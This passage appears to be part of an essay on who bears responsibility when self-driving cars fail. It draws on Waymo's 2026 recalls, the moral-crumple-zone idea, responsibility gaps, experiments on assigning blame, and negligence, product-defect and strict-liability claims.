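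Waymo said the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave more weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. Elliot Slade, a passenger in the Bay Area, told The Washington Times (2026) that his car began to behave erratically as the lanes merged. A human driver can also be confused by a merge and end up on the wrong side of the cones, but most would realise their mistake and slow down when they saw workers and machinery ahead. The defect allowed Waymo's cars to carry on "at speed".

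The Phoenix cases are the best argument for giving road authorities some of the responsibility. These were planned closures, so a reliable electronic notice could have kept the cars away even if they missed every sign. However, Waymo's remedy included operational changes to better identify planned construction zones, which suggests the company could have obtained at least some of this information earlier.

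Waymo also knew about the problem by late April. After the Phoenix cases, its safety committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved its response to closures. Despite the restriction, the Bay Area cases followed a month later, with cars misreading cones rather than ramp signs. Waymo then took its cars off freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami (SFist, 2026), and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other hazards and slow the car whenever it might be in one. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, although Nusca dates the gradual return of passenger rides to late July.

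The cars kept entering closed lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites recall documents that list eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. In one early November incident, three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesperson said Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. Waymo then paused freeway operations nationwide, in Austin and the four areas from May, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

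According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo has pointed out that nobody was hurt and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". The first point is true, but the two recalls describe 24 entries into closed lanes, which are too few to show that the risk is low. If each entry carried the same independent risk, 24 without a collision would still be compatible with a collision risk of about 12% per entry, at the 95% confidence level. Waymo's low overall injury rate does not settle the matter either, because it averages over all the roads its cars use, and roadworks account for few of those miles. It is also hard to accept that the incidents were isolated after a recall for the same behaviour.

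In late November, Waymo issued another recall over closed freeway lanes, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. The company has no fix yet and is keeping the vehicles off freeways for now.

### An officer's hand

A second recall filed on the same day covered the same 4,488 vehicles and concerned police and other emergency workers directing traffic by hand. It came after a collision involving a Waymo car that had obeyed an officer's directions at an intersection before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals.

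A human driver who loses sight of an officer behind a passing truck assumes the officer is still there and the instruction still holds. The officer could hardly have prevented the collision, because nobody directing traffic can stay visible to every camera at a junction. Waymo could have prevented it, and finished updating the cars on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

The other police incident took place on Interstate 280 in San Francisco in early November, during a traffic break, in which highway patrol officers drive ahead of the traffic to slow it or hold it back. A Waymo car tried to get past them and briefly drove on to the shoulder, Rivers reports, and video showed an officer swerving in front of it. Most drivers would understand that police holding back traffic do not want anyone to overtake, even if a lane is open. Advance notice would not have helped much,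 because California's new electronic orders to clear an area give a company two minutes to respond, which is a long time when the traffic break is moving down the freeway.

### Who should have adapted

Waymo was responsible in most of these cases, though for different reasons. The stop arm and the officer's hand signal were clear, so the software was at fault. In the freeway closures, the company's decision to keep sending cars mattered more as the incidents accumulated. The first car to miss a ramp sign in Phoenix exposed a weakness that Waymo may not have known about. By October the company had run a recall, told regulators what was wrong and put the cars back on freeways, so it had good reason to watch for a recurrence. Yet the cars did not come off the freeways again until November, after an order from the state.

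An operator can always prevent an incident by keeping its cars off the road, so if ability alone were enough, it would be responsible for every incident. The test also requires that reasonable effort could have prevented the incident. An operator would have to shut down its service to avoid every street where a crew might put out a cone, but it gives up much less by avoiding freeways in five areas while continuing city rides.

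Road authorities have duties too, but the law has defined them with human drivers in mind. Under California's Government Code, a public body may have to compensate people injured by a "dangerous condition" of its property, meaning one that creates a substantial risk of injury when people use the property with due care and in a foreseeable way. The injured person must also show that an employee's negligence created the condition, or that the public body knew or should have known about it in time to act. A closure marked with correctly placed cones that any careful driver would understand will usually not count as a dangerous condition, even if a robotaxi misreads it.

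A self-driving car company could argue that this standard requires a highway department to provide for its machines, just as it provides for lorries with high roofs. Thousands of self-driving cars now use public roads, and after 24 recorded entries a department can hardly call another entry unforeseeable. But a lorry's height is fixed and its owner can state it in advance, whereas the weaknesses of driving software differ between companies and change with each release, as the school-bus case showed. A duty to accommodate these weaknesses would make road crews responsible for faults they cannot see and give developers less reason to fix them.

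A road authority has a much weaker defence when its own work falls below standard. Missing cones and worn-out lane markings mislead people as well as software, and the authority should share responsibility for a crash these defects help to cause, whichever was driving.

### Four remedies

Developers, operators and governments have four main ways to reduce these failures. These approaches differ in who bears the cost and who is accountable when the approach fails.

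| Remedy | Who pays | Who becomes answerable if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | The developer | The developer |
| Machine-readable roads and closures | Road authorities, and so taxpayers; companies pay to connect | Whoever published wrong or late data, or the company that ignored correct data |
| A narrower operating domain | The operator, in lost fares; passengers, in slower trips | The operator, for setting or enforcing the limits badly |
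| Separate lanes | Taxpayers or toll payers; other road users, who lose space | The lane's owner for its upkeep and access; the operator for the driving |

Better software keeps the cost and responsibility with whoever profits from the cars. It also has the widest reach, since one update can correct thousands of cars in days, but that reach makes a bad update dangerous, as the school-bus case showed. Two Waymo recalls, over its cars' behaviour around school buses and in construction zones, did not end that behaviour. As Waymo expands to more cities, its cars will meet more local conditions that developers have not anticipated, a connection The Star makes in *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

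Machine-readable closures would help most with planned roadworks. The US Department of Transportation already supports a common data format for publishing them, the Work Zone Data Exchange, but road agencies don't have to use it. California's electronic orders to clear an area are compulsory, but Sierra Daily News explains that they are for emergency officials dealing with a public safety incident, so they are little use to a contractor resurfacing a lane overnight.

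A missing electronic notice can make it harder to assign responsibility for a crash. Suppose a crew closes a lane at 11 p.m. but nobody enters the closure in the database until midnight, and at 11:30 a robotaxi drives through the cones and injures a worker. The developer, which without the database would clearly have to explain why its car ignored the cones, can blame the late entry, and the worker's own employer may become a defendant. Legislators could avoid this by treating the data as a supplement and requiring cars to obey physical cones whether or not a notice exists. That seems the better rule, since cyclists and human drivers will still rely on the cones.

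Narrowing the operating domain is the quickest remedy, and Waymo has used it repeatedly. It also makes responsibility fairly clear, because the operator decides where the cars go. But the operator still has to know when a car has reached the limit of that domain. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo filed a recall in May 2026 because its cars might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads, and it had already updated its maps and tightened its weather limits by 20 April. A month later, it suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather, after cars had driven into flooded areas. Keeping cars off flooded streets is harder than keeping them off freeways, because it depends on forecasts and on recognising water in time.

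Separate lanes for self-driving cars would remove many of the encounters that depend on interpreting other people's behavior, because there would be no school buses and few pedestrians. Crews would still have to close the lanes for repairs, and the cars would have to leave them to reach anyone's front door. Separate lanes make more sense for freight or a fixed shuttle route than for robotaxis. They also take space from people who did not ask for self-driving cars, which has happened before.

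### The jaywalking precedent

People on foot once used American streets much more freely. The historian Peter Norton describes in *Fighting Traffic* (2008) how pedestrians in the early twentieth century crossed wherever they liked and children played in the road. When cars began to kill many of them, newspapers and judges mostly blamed the motorists. In 1923 more than 40,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition for a law that would have required every car to have a device limiting its speed to 25 mph.

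Car dealers and motoring clubs campaigned against the proposal, and voters rejected it. The industry and its allies then worked to change what people thought a street was for. They popularised the word "jaywalker", from "jay", an insult for a country person who did not know how to behave in a city. In 1925 Los Angeles adopted a traffic code that restricted where pedestrians could cross, and cities across the country used it as a model. Within about a decade, a person hit in the middle of the road came to be seen as partly at fault rather than as the victim of a reckless driver.

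Supporters of machine-readable roads and separate lanes can find some encouragement in the history of streets. No group of road users has a natural claim to them, and governments have redesigned them for a new vehicle before. That change had benefits, such as faster travel and more predictable traffic. If self-driving cars turn out to injure far fewer people than human drivers do, redesigning streets again might save lives, which would be a better reason than the motor industry had in the 1920s.

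The objection is that pedestrians gave up space and convenience so that other people could travel faster, and took on much of the blame for their own deaths. In the Tempe crash, the rule that cities adopted in the 1920s was still an assumption in Uber's code, and the NTSB still counted Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk among the contributing factors.

Self-driving cars could in principle reverse the arrangement in which pedestrians give way to cars. Adam Millard-Ball, a planning scholar, argued in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018) that people on foot usually give way because a human driver might be drunk, distracted or unwilling to stop. If they know that a car will always stop, they can step out whenever they like. That would help pedestrians but make it harder to run a self-driving taxi service on busy streets, so companies might come to favour fences or stricter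 enforcement against jaywalking. In California, stricter enforcement would require the state to undo a recent decision, because since 2023 police there may stop a pedestrian for crossing outside a crosswalk only if there is an immediate danger of a collision.

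## The human who takes the blame

In the 1920s, pedestrians came to bear much of the blame for deaths on streets that other people had reorganised around the car. People who supervise automated machines can end up in a similar position. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) named this position after the part of a car that protects the driver by folding up in a crash and absorbing the force. The human operator in a moral crumple zone absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

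The definition applies when an operator had only limited control over what a system did but people still hold the operator responsible for its failure, whether or not anyone intends this. Elish writes about blame in newspapers and official reports, mostly American ones, rather than legal liability, though she expects that blame to influence liability. She developed the idea from two accidents that did not involve cars.

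### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The reactor shut itself down and a relief valve then opened to release pressure, both as designed, but the valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. Backup water could not get through because somebody had left valves closed after a routine test two days earlier.

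The operators knew something was badly wrong, but not what. No instrument directly showed how much cooling water was left, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full while the reactor lost water. Nothing in the control room showed the closed valves either. The operators concluded there was too much water and shut off the remaining emergency pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of its core melted.

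Two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". An Associated Press story in May opened with operators turning a minor accident into a major one, and mentioned the poor design of control rooms only at the end. A presidential commission described problems throughout the plant's organisation but also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

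That is true but incomplete. The core would probably have survived if the operators had left the pumps running. It would also have survived if the relief valve had closed, and perhaps if the managers had shut the reactor down during the weeks when the pipe kept clogging. "Human failures" can include those of managers and designers, but as Elish notes, people who talk about human error usually mean the operator's.

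### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without that reading, and the flight computers switched to a mode in which they no longer prevented a stall. A plane stalls when its nose is too high for the wings to hold it up. One of the two junior pilots pulled back on the stick, which raised the nose, when he needed to push forward to lower it.

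These pilots had more information than the operators at Three Mile Island. A synthetic voice announced "stall", and at first they had plenty of height to recover. But neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and for a time one pushed while the other pulled. When the nose was extremely high, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose made the reading valid again and restarted the warning, so the right response seemed to make things worse. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

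French investigators described a combination of causes, including the frozen tubes, the feedback from the aircraft's systems, and the pilots' training and response. American news coverage focused on the pilots. A CNN story mentioned only in its second half that Airbus knew these tubes could ice up and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this plane.

Elish thinks the rules for autopilots encourage blaming the pilot. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. An autopilot can therefore hand a confusing emergency to a pilot who is out of practice and still meet its specification. If investigators find that it met the specification, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed.

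In May 2026, however, a Paris appeals court convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible for the crash", according to Daily Sabah's *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026). A lower court had acquitted both companies in 2023. It found some "imprudence" but no certain causal link to the crash, Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports. The appeals court fined each company the maximum of €225,000, less than €1,000 for each person who died. Air France said it would appeal, according to Statement's *Air France and Airbus Found Guilty over Fatal 2009 Rio Crash* (2026).

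The verdict supports the view that the early coverage had overlooked the companies. It also means that a moral crumple zone need not be permanent, although this one took seventeen years to undo. The word "solely" is hard to accept as a statement about causes, since a pilot did hold the nose up. It makes more sense as a finding about guilt, because a panicking pilot can cause a crash without deserving punishment for it.

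### Scapegoats and deserved blame

The operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of Flight 447 differ from scapegoats, who are usually chosen on purpose and may have had nothing to do with the failure. The operators and pilots did contribute to what happened, and the design of their jobs, the certification rules and the first news stories were enough to direct the blame at them without anyone planning it.

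Operators do not always get the blame. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Technicians had triggered the fault by typing a wrong series of commands too quickly, yet the New York Times attributed the overdoses to a "Computer Mistake" in a headline. Elish suggests some reasons why the technicians were not blamed. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians could not have known about the overdoses, because the display showed that the machine had not delivered the dose. The software had also plainly failed to do what its designers wanted.

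If this is right, a moral crumple zone is most likely when an accident gets immediate publicity, the operator could see at least part of the problem and the machine worked as designed. The Tempe crash met the first two conditions, since it was publicized immediately and the safety driver could have seen the pedestrian by watching the road. The software had misclassified the pedestrian, so it had not simply worked as designed, but within days the city's police chief was saying that Uber would "likely not be at fault". Elish chose her cases to illustrate an idea, so they are weak evidence of how often moral crumple zones occur.

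The idea is also easy to overuse, because hardly any operator has full control of a complex system. Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, and she gives no measure of how much blame would have been fair. A reasonable test is whether the operator gets more blame than their conduct supports, while people with at least as much control get less than their conduct supports. An operator who deserves some blame can still meet this test.

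### When blame has nowhere to land

The idea of a moral crumple zone implies that others deserve some of the blame, but some philosophers think that with certain machines no one does. Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. The manual for an ordinary machine explains what it will do, and the operator accepts responsibility by switching it on. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.

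A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory does not fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and nobody was operating the lift. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap, because nobody has enough control over the machine to be responsible for what it does.

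In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) makes a similar argument about an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argues that the programmers are not responsible if they warned the army of the risk, or if the weapon has learned to make choices they could not predict. The commanding officer is not responsible, in his view, if the weapon really chose its own target. Nor is the weapon, because it cannot suffer and so cannot be punished. The army could declare the officer responsible anyway, but Sparrow objects that this might punish the officer for actions they did not control. The army would then have filled the gap in responsibility by creating what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

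Several critics think the responsibility gap can be closed more fairly, or never existed. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, looks for responsibility throughout the military chain of command. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapons do. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026), a conference paper on human control of AI, reports that Köhler, Roughley and Sauer argue that the familiar standards of negligence and recklessness cover the vast majority of supposed gaps.

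The argument from negligence seems the best of these for self-driving cars. Waymo can test each software release before sending it to its cars, so they are not much like Matthias's lift. A developer may also know that a kind of mistake is likely even if it can't predict a particular one. After its first recall over construction zones, Waymo knew that its cars were likely to make mistakes involving closed lanes.

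Gaps may still exist in a weaker form. In *Responsibility Gaps*, an overview of the debate, Da Silva (2024) says there is a gap when the blame that people can fairly bear adds up to less than the harm seems to call for. Da Silva cites the philosopher Philip Pettit's example of a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people. An official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts could not identify any individual who was seriously enough at fault.

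Under this definition, a crash can involve both a gap and a moral crumple zone. Suppose a death seems to warrant 100 units of blame. The safety driver deserves 20, the managers deserve 50, and nobody deserves the other 30. If the public gives the driver 90 and the managers 10, the driver receives 70 units too many, including 40 that the managers deserved and 30 that nobody deserved.

Real blame cannot be measured in units, and it need not add up to a fixed total. But the example separates two mistakes that need different remedies. An investigator can correct the first by showing what the managers did. The second will persist until people accept that part of a disaster may be nobody's fault. Matthias thinks societies already accept this for some accidents and share the cost through insurance and taxes.

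The first mistake is much easier to establish in Tempe, because Uber had good reason to expect operators to stop watching. Nobody would be to blame for a crash if the developer had been careful, the car had been well tested, and the supervisor had been alert but had no time to react. Such crashes probably happen, but anyone who claims to have found one should first have looked hard for negligence.

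### Blame in experiments

Experiments can show how people assign blame when researchers control the facts. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2020) reports five studies in which people read about a car that had killed a pedestrian. Most of the cars had a main driver and a second driver whose job was to correct the first, and either could be a human or a machine.

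When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. For example, if the human was driving safely and the machine swerved into a pedestrian, they mostly blamed the machine. When both drivers made mistakes, with the main driver staying on a fatal course and the second failing to intervene, participants blamed the human more, though how much more varied widely.

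| Study | Participants analysed | What they read | Extra blame for the human (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short story | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short story | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Dilemma: kill one pedestrian or five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Mock newspaper article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the United States | Mock newspaper article | 2.6 |

The first two studies also showed that a machine gets less blame for the same mistake when it has a human partner. In the first, participants gave the machine 68 points of blame when both drivers were machines, 57 when the second driver was human and 53 when the main driver was human. In the second, the machine received 76 points when the car was fully automated and 60 or 49 when it shared control with a human.

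Awad and colleagues worry that juries will be too lenient with manufacturers and suggest that federal safety rules may have to compensate. Their fifth study, which used a national sample and is the best guide to a jury among the five, makes this less alarming. In it, both the human and the machine averaged between 65 and 70 points, and jurors who felt that way would be unlikely to let a manufacturer off. However, the study did not include a fully automated car, so it can't show how much a human partner would have reduced the machine's blame.

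Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, found a much larger difference. They recruited 250 licensed drivers, excluded 12 who failed attention checks, and gave each person one of five stories about a driver called Robyn. In every story the car drives itself without trouble for a long time, then meets something it cannot handle and signals Robyn to take over immediately. Robyn fails to, and the car crashes. Robyn has been paying full attention in one version, and in the other four has been distracted, briefly or for longer, by daydreaming or by choosing to use the entertainment system.

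On a 100-point scale, participants rated Robyn, the driver, as more responsible than the vehicle by about 65 points and more responsible than the manufacturer by about 56. They understood that a distracted driver was less aware of the road and less able to take over, yet they blamed Robyn somewhat more when distracted and did not blame the manufacturer more. They also drew no clear distinction between deliberate distraction (reading the news) and unintentional distraction (daydreaming).

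In explaining their judgments, many participants wrote that Robyn had chosen to use the car and should have known from the manual what it required. A few, who blamed Robyn less, mentioned that people get distracted easily and react slowly. Most of the sample had rarely or never driven such a car, and the researchers told them nothing about how hard supervision is. It probably also mattered that Robyn's car asked for help, whereas the machines in the other experiments simply failed to avoid the pedestrian.

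Telling people about an organisation's failings may not help the operator much either. In an experiment from *In the loop, out of sync*, 520 people read about a patient who died after a hospital's AI system wrongly gave them low priority. When the story described a system that failed the researchers' conditions for meaningful human control, participants blamed the hospital's IT staff and board more, but they did not blame the nurse who operated it any less. The result may not carry over from hospitals to roads, but if it does, a sociotechnical account of a crash would lead people to blame others as well without blaming the operator much less.

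### Why people supervise automation badly

Whether the participants were unfair to Robyn depends on what a person in that seat can do. Someone supervising a machine that almost never fails has little to think about, so their mind wanders even when they try to concentrate. After an alarm, they have to work out what is happening, choose a response and carry it out, while a car at 45 mph travels about 20 metres every second. Beckers and colleagues point out that even highly trained pilots struggle to supervise an autopilot for long periods.

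Supervisors also lose skill, because they practise less as the automation does more. When the automation fails, it tends to leave them with a situation that was too difficult for it to handle. Both junior pilots of Flight 447 had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus planes, where pilots do more monitoring than flying. On that flight, they had to fly by hand at high altitude without reliable airspeed readings.

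### Hard cases

A driver who ignores repeated warnings to watch the road has little claim to be in a moral crumple zone, because the warnings restore some of the awareness that automation takes away and looking up requires no special skill. The driver has a stronger claim if the warnings are unreliable. Flight 447's stall warning stopped when the stall was at its worst, and a driver who hears false alarms every day will learn to ignore a real one. The manufacturer may also share the blame if the system kept running after the driver ignored its warnings. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida jury divided fault between an inattentive driver and the company.

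The safety driver watching a video is a more mixed case. When Elish wrote about the Tempe crash, it was still unclear whether Rafaela Vasquez had been looking at a work screen or a television show. It later emerged that a show was streaming throughout the trip, which makes the crash a weaker example because she chose to put the show on, whereas people don't usually choose to lose concentration. She deserved blame for that choice, but managers with more control over the whole arrangement faced no charges, so the crash still meets the test for a moral crumple zone. It would be a much stronger example if she had only been daydreaming, though the Robyn experiment suggests the public would have blamed her about as much.

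A remote worker who handles several cars may have the least control of all. The worker sees only what the cameras send and may have seconds to answer a question about a street in another state. Matthias describes a similar case, in which a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle through a sandstorm on Mars, with a signal delay of 20 minutes, and the vehicle falls into a hole. He thinks we would not blame the technician or anybody else. The conclusion that nobody else is to blame does not carry over to robotaxis, because a company chooses how clear the picture is, how long the worker has to reply and how many cars one person handles. If two cars need help at once, the worker has to neglect one, and Porter and colleagues would not accept a role whose duties conflict in this way as a basis for responsibility.

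The worker in Michigan who wrongly told a Waymo car in Austin that a school bus had no active signals may simply have been careless, but that is hard to judge without knowing what was on the screen and what else the worker had to deal with. An article on AIhub, a website about AI research, adds that people in such positions take the blame and also keep correcting the system's mistakes, while everyone else credits the AI with the resulting reliability. A remote worker could become known for a single wrong answer after a year of correct ones that nobody noticed.

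Elish also extends the concept to people outside the car, which probably takes it too far. Google's early test cars were rear-ended surprisingly often, and the company publicly blamed the other drivers. She suggests that the cars may have been slower or more cautious than the people behind them expected. That may be so, but those people had full control of their own vehicles and could have left more space.

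### Accepting the job of watching

The people who blamed Robyn had a serious argument. Robyn chose to use the car, and the manual required drivers to be ready to take over. Matthias likewise writes that an operator who puts a machine into operation as specified "signals her acceptance" of responsibility. Car makers rely on the same reasoning. In 2015 Elon Musk said Tesla's new steering software was "almost to the point where you can take your hands off", but insisted that drivers keep their hands on the wheel and remain responsible. A safety driver has accepted the task even more clearly, because the employer pays the driver to watch.

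But accepting a task commits people only to what they are able to do. Someone who promises to hold their breath for ten minutes may be foolish to promise, but is not to blame for breathing. Similarly, a driver can agree to put the phone away and look at the road, but agreeing to stay alert for hours does not make it possible. Blaming the driver for not refusing the task is fair only if the driver knew how hard it was. Beckers and colleagues suspect that most people do not know, though such blame will become fairer as the problem becomes better known.

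Whoever signs Champagne and Tonkens's blank cheque accepts responsibility for whatever the machine does. They have in mind a signer of high standing, who would presumably have some say over whether to use the machine at all. An hourly worker would have no such say and might sign only because the job required it, so the blank cheque may not avoid this difficulty.

The employer also designs the safety driver's job, deciding how long a shift lasts, whether anyone else is in the car, whether somebody reviews the footage and what happens when the driver looks away. Uber changed several of these things after the Tempe crash, so it could presumably have changed them before. This suggests blaming safety drivers for what they choose to do, such as watching television, and blaming whoever designed the job for lapses that almost any driver would eventually have.

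Google went further and tried to remove the job. By 2016 it had given up on a car that would drive itself until something difficult happened and then hand over to a human, because it did not think it could reasonably solve the handover problem. Passengers in the cars of Waymo, which grew out of that project, do not have to watch the road, but people in offices like the one in Michigan now do some of the watching.

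## Fault, defect and strict liability

A person injured in a self-driving car crash has to make a legal claim to get compensation. There are three main types of claim, and the type determines which facts matter. In a negligence claim, the injured person argues that somebody took less than reasonable care. In a product claim, they argue that the car, its software or its warnings were defective. Under strict liability for an activity, they only have to show that the activity caused the harm.

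The names can be confusing, because American lawyers also call many product claims "strict liability". In these claims, the claimant does not have to prove carelessness but still has to prove a defect, which may be harder.

### One crash, three claims

In the invented case used earlier, a robotaxi drives through a foreman's correctly placed cones at night and breaks a road worker's leg. A manager at the developer had hidden test results that revealed the weakness, and a separate company runs the fleet. The tests covered 200 night-time lane closures, and the software drove into six of them. A more cautious version, which slowed down whenever it might be near roadworks, drove into none but added about a minute to trips on those streets. The worker had left his reflective vest in the truck. His injury cost him $400,000 in treatment, lost wages and pain, and no statute specifies in advance who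 has to pay.

| | Negligence | Product defect | Strict liability for the activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central question | Did somebody take less than reasonable care? | Was the car, or the information that came with it, unreasonably dangerous? | Did the car's driving injure the worker? |
| What the worker must prove | Duty, carelessness, causation, loss | Defect, causation, loss | Causation, loss |
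| Best evidence | Emails, test results, staffing records | Test data, software, a safer design | Footage of the collision, medical bills |
| What drops out | Weaknesses that nobody was careless in creating | Who made each decision, and why | Nearly everything before the collision |

The worker's best negligence claim is against the developer, which as an employer is liable for what its manager did at work. American judges sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge, in which Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is careless if B < P × L. If fixing the software would have delayed the launch at a cost of $300,000, and launching without the fix carried a one in five chance of a $4 million crash, the expected loss was $800,000 and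 a careful company would have waited.

These sums depend on what the developer knew or ought to have known, so the hidden results are the most important evidence. The worker must first obtain them, usually through a court-supervised exchange of documents. His claim against the fleet operator is weaker because the operator had no reason to suspect the software. In most American states he cannot sue his own employer for negligence, because workers' compensation covers part of his loss regardless of fault. The developer may still be able to bring the employer into the case.

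A negligence claim can cover much of a sociotechnical explanation, including training, staffing and supervision. It fails when the arrangement was dangerous but each party behaved reasonably. Suppose nobody had tested night-time closures because the developer and the operator each had good reason to think the other was doing it. The car would have been just as dangerous, but the worker might recover no damages.

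For a product claim, the claimant has to identify the kind of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the design, such as a badly soldered sensor. The software ran as its developer wrote it, so the claimant has to argue that the design itself was defective. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) explains the two tests that Florida, for example, uses for this. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect in intended or foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it.

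The worker has a good case under both tests. Most people expect a driverless taxi to stay out of a coned-off lane, though the developer could reply that the public has no settled expectations of such new technology. The cautious version of the software is an existing alternative design that would have avoided all six failures while adding a minute to each trip. The developer would probably say that this version also braked for roadworks that were not there and risked rear-end collisions. The jury would then need expert evidence about how often that happened.

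A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn people about a danger. This kind of defect is a poor fit for the crash because the worker had no chance to read the car's manual. He could argue that a proper warning would have led the operator to avoid streets with roadworks, but he would have to prove it.

The manager's dishonesty is irrelevant to the product claim. Software that drives through cones is equally defective whether someone hid the test results or nobody thought to run the tests. The worker therefore doesn't have to prove what people knew, but the money this saves may go to expert witnesses. Florida requires expert testimony to prove a design defect, and specialists who can analyse driving software are expensive relative to a $400,000 claim. In the European Union, the revised Product Liability Directive should ease this problem for products that reach the market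 after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product and allows a court to presume a defect if one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

Under a Florida statute, juries judge a design by the technology that existed when the manufacturer made the product. Software updates make that date unclear. A robotaxi that left the factory in 2024 may have hit the worker while running software installed a week earlier, and courts will have to decide which date counts.

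Strict liability for the activity would be the easiest claim for the worker to prove. Courts have traditionally reserved it for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, and American courts do not usually extend it to driving. If a court or legislature did extend it to driverless taxis, he would only need to show that the car hit him and broke his leg. Nobody would have to examine the software, the manager's emails or the foreman's cones. Causation could still be difficult to prove if, for instance, a drunk driver had pushed the robotaxi into the closed lane.

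The worker would get his money sooner, but nobody would have to explain in public why the car failed to respond to the cones. Uber's quick settlement with Elaine Herzberg's family had a similar effect, and only a separate federal investigation revealed the company's part in her death.

The missing vest matters because of comparative fault, the rule that divides responsibility for a harm between parties by percentage. Suppose the fleet operator ignored complaints about its cars, and the jury assigns 10% of the responsibility to the worker, 60% to the developer and 30% to the operator. The worker loses his 10% and can claim $240,000 from the developer and $120,000 from the operator. If the operator is bankrupt, the result depends on the state. In Florida each defendant usually owes only its own share, so the worker would lose the $120,000. In a state with "joint and several" liability, the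 developer might have to pay the operator's share too.

### Judging software like a driver

If a person had driven through the cones, the worker's lawyer would not have needed test data to show negligence, because a careful driver stays out of a closed lane. William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of self-driving cars, propose in *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023) that courts judge software in the same way. If a competent and careful human driver would have avoided the crash, a court would find the "computer driver" negligent, without making the software a legal person, and the manufacturer would have to pay, much as an employer pays for an employee's careless driving.

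Ryan Abbott's *The Reasonable Computer* (2018) would also have courts judge the machine's behaviour rather than its design, but its aim is to encourage automation that prevents accidents. A manufacturer that could show its machine was safer than a reasonable person would therefore face negligence claims instead of strict product liability. Once computers are reliably safer than people, Abbott would judge people by what a reasonable computer would have done, so a human driver could be negligent for failing to react as quickly as software.

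With footage of the car passing the cones, the worker would probably win his case under either proposal. The main objection to Widen and Koopman's standard is that people and software have different abilities. On an unlit road, a careful human might not see a worker without a reflective vest until too late, whereas a laser sensor would detect him easily. Software that ignored the sensor could still pass a test based on human drivers, so the worker needs to keep his product claim for such cases.

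Developers are more likely to complain about the reverse case, where a fleet that crashes far less often than human drivers has to pay for one mistake no human would make. That complaint is weaker, because a person with 30 years of clean driving also has to pay for a single careless crash.

A more serious problem with Abbott's proposal is that a manufacturer could use its good average record to escape the rule that would have helped a particular victim. The worker's treatment costs the same however safe the rest of the fleet is. Abbott's later step would also make ordinary motorists liable for having human reaction times, which is hard to reconcile with negligence as a lack of reasonable care.

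### Automatic payment by manufacturers

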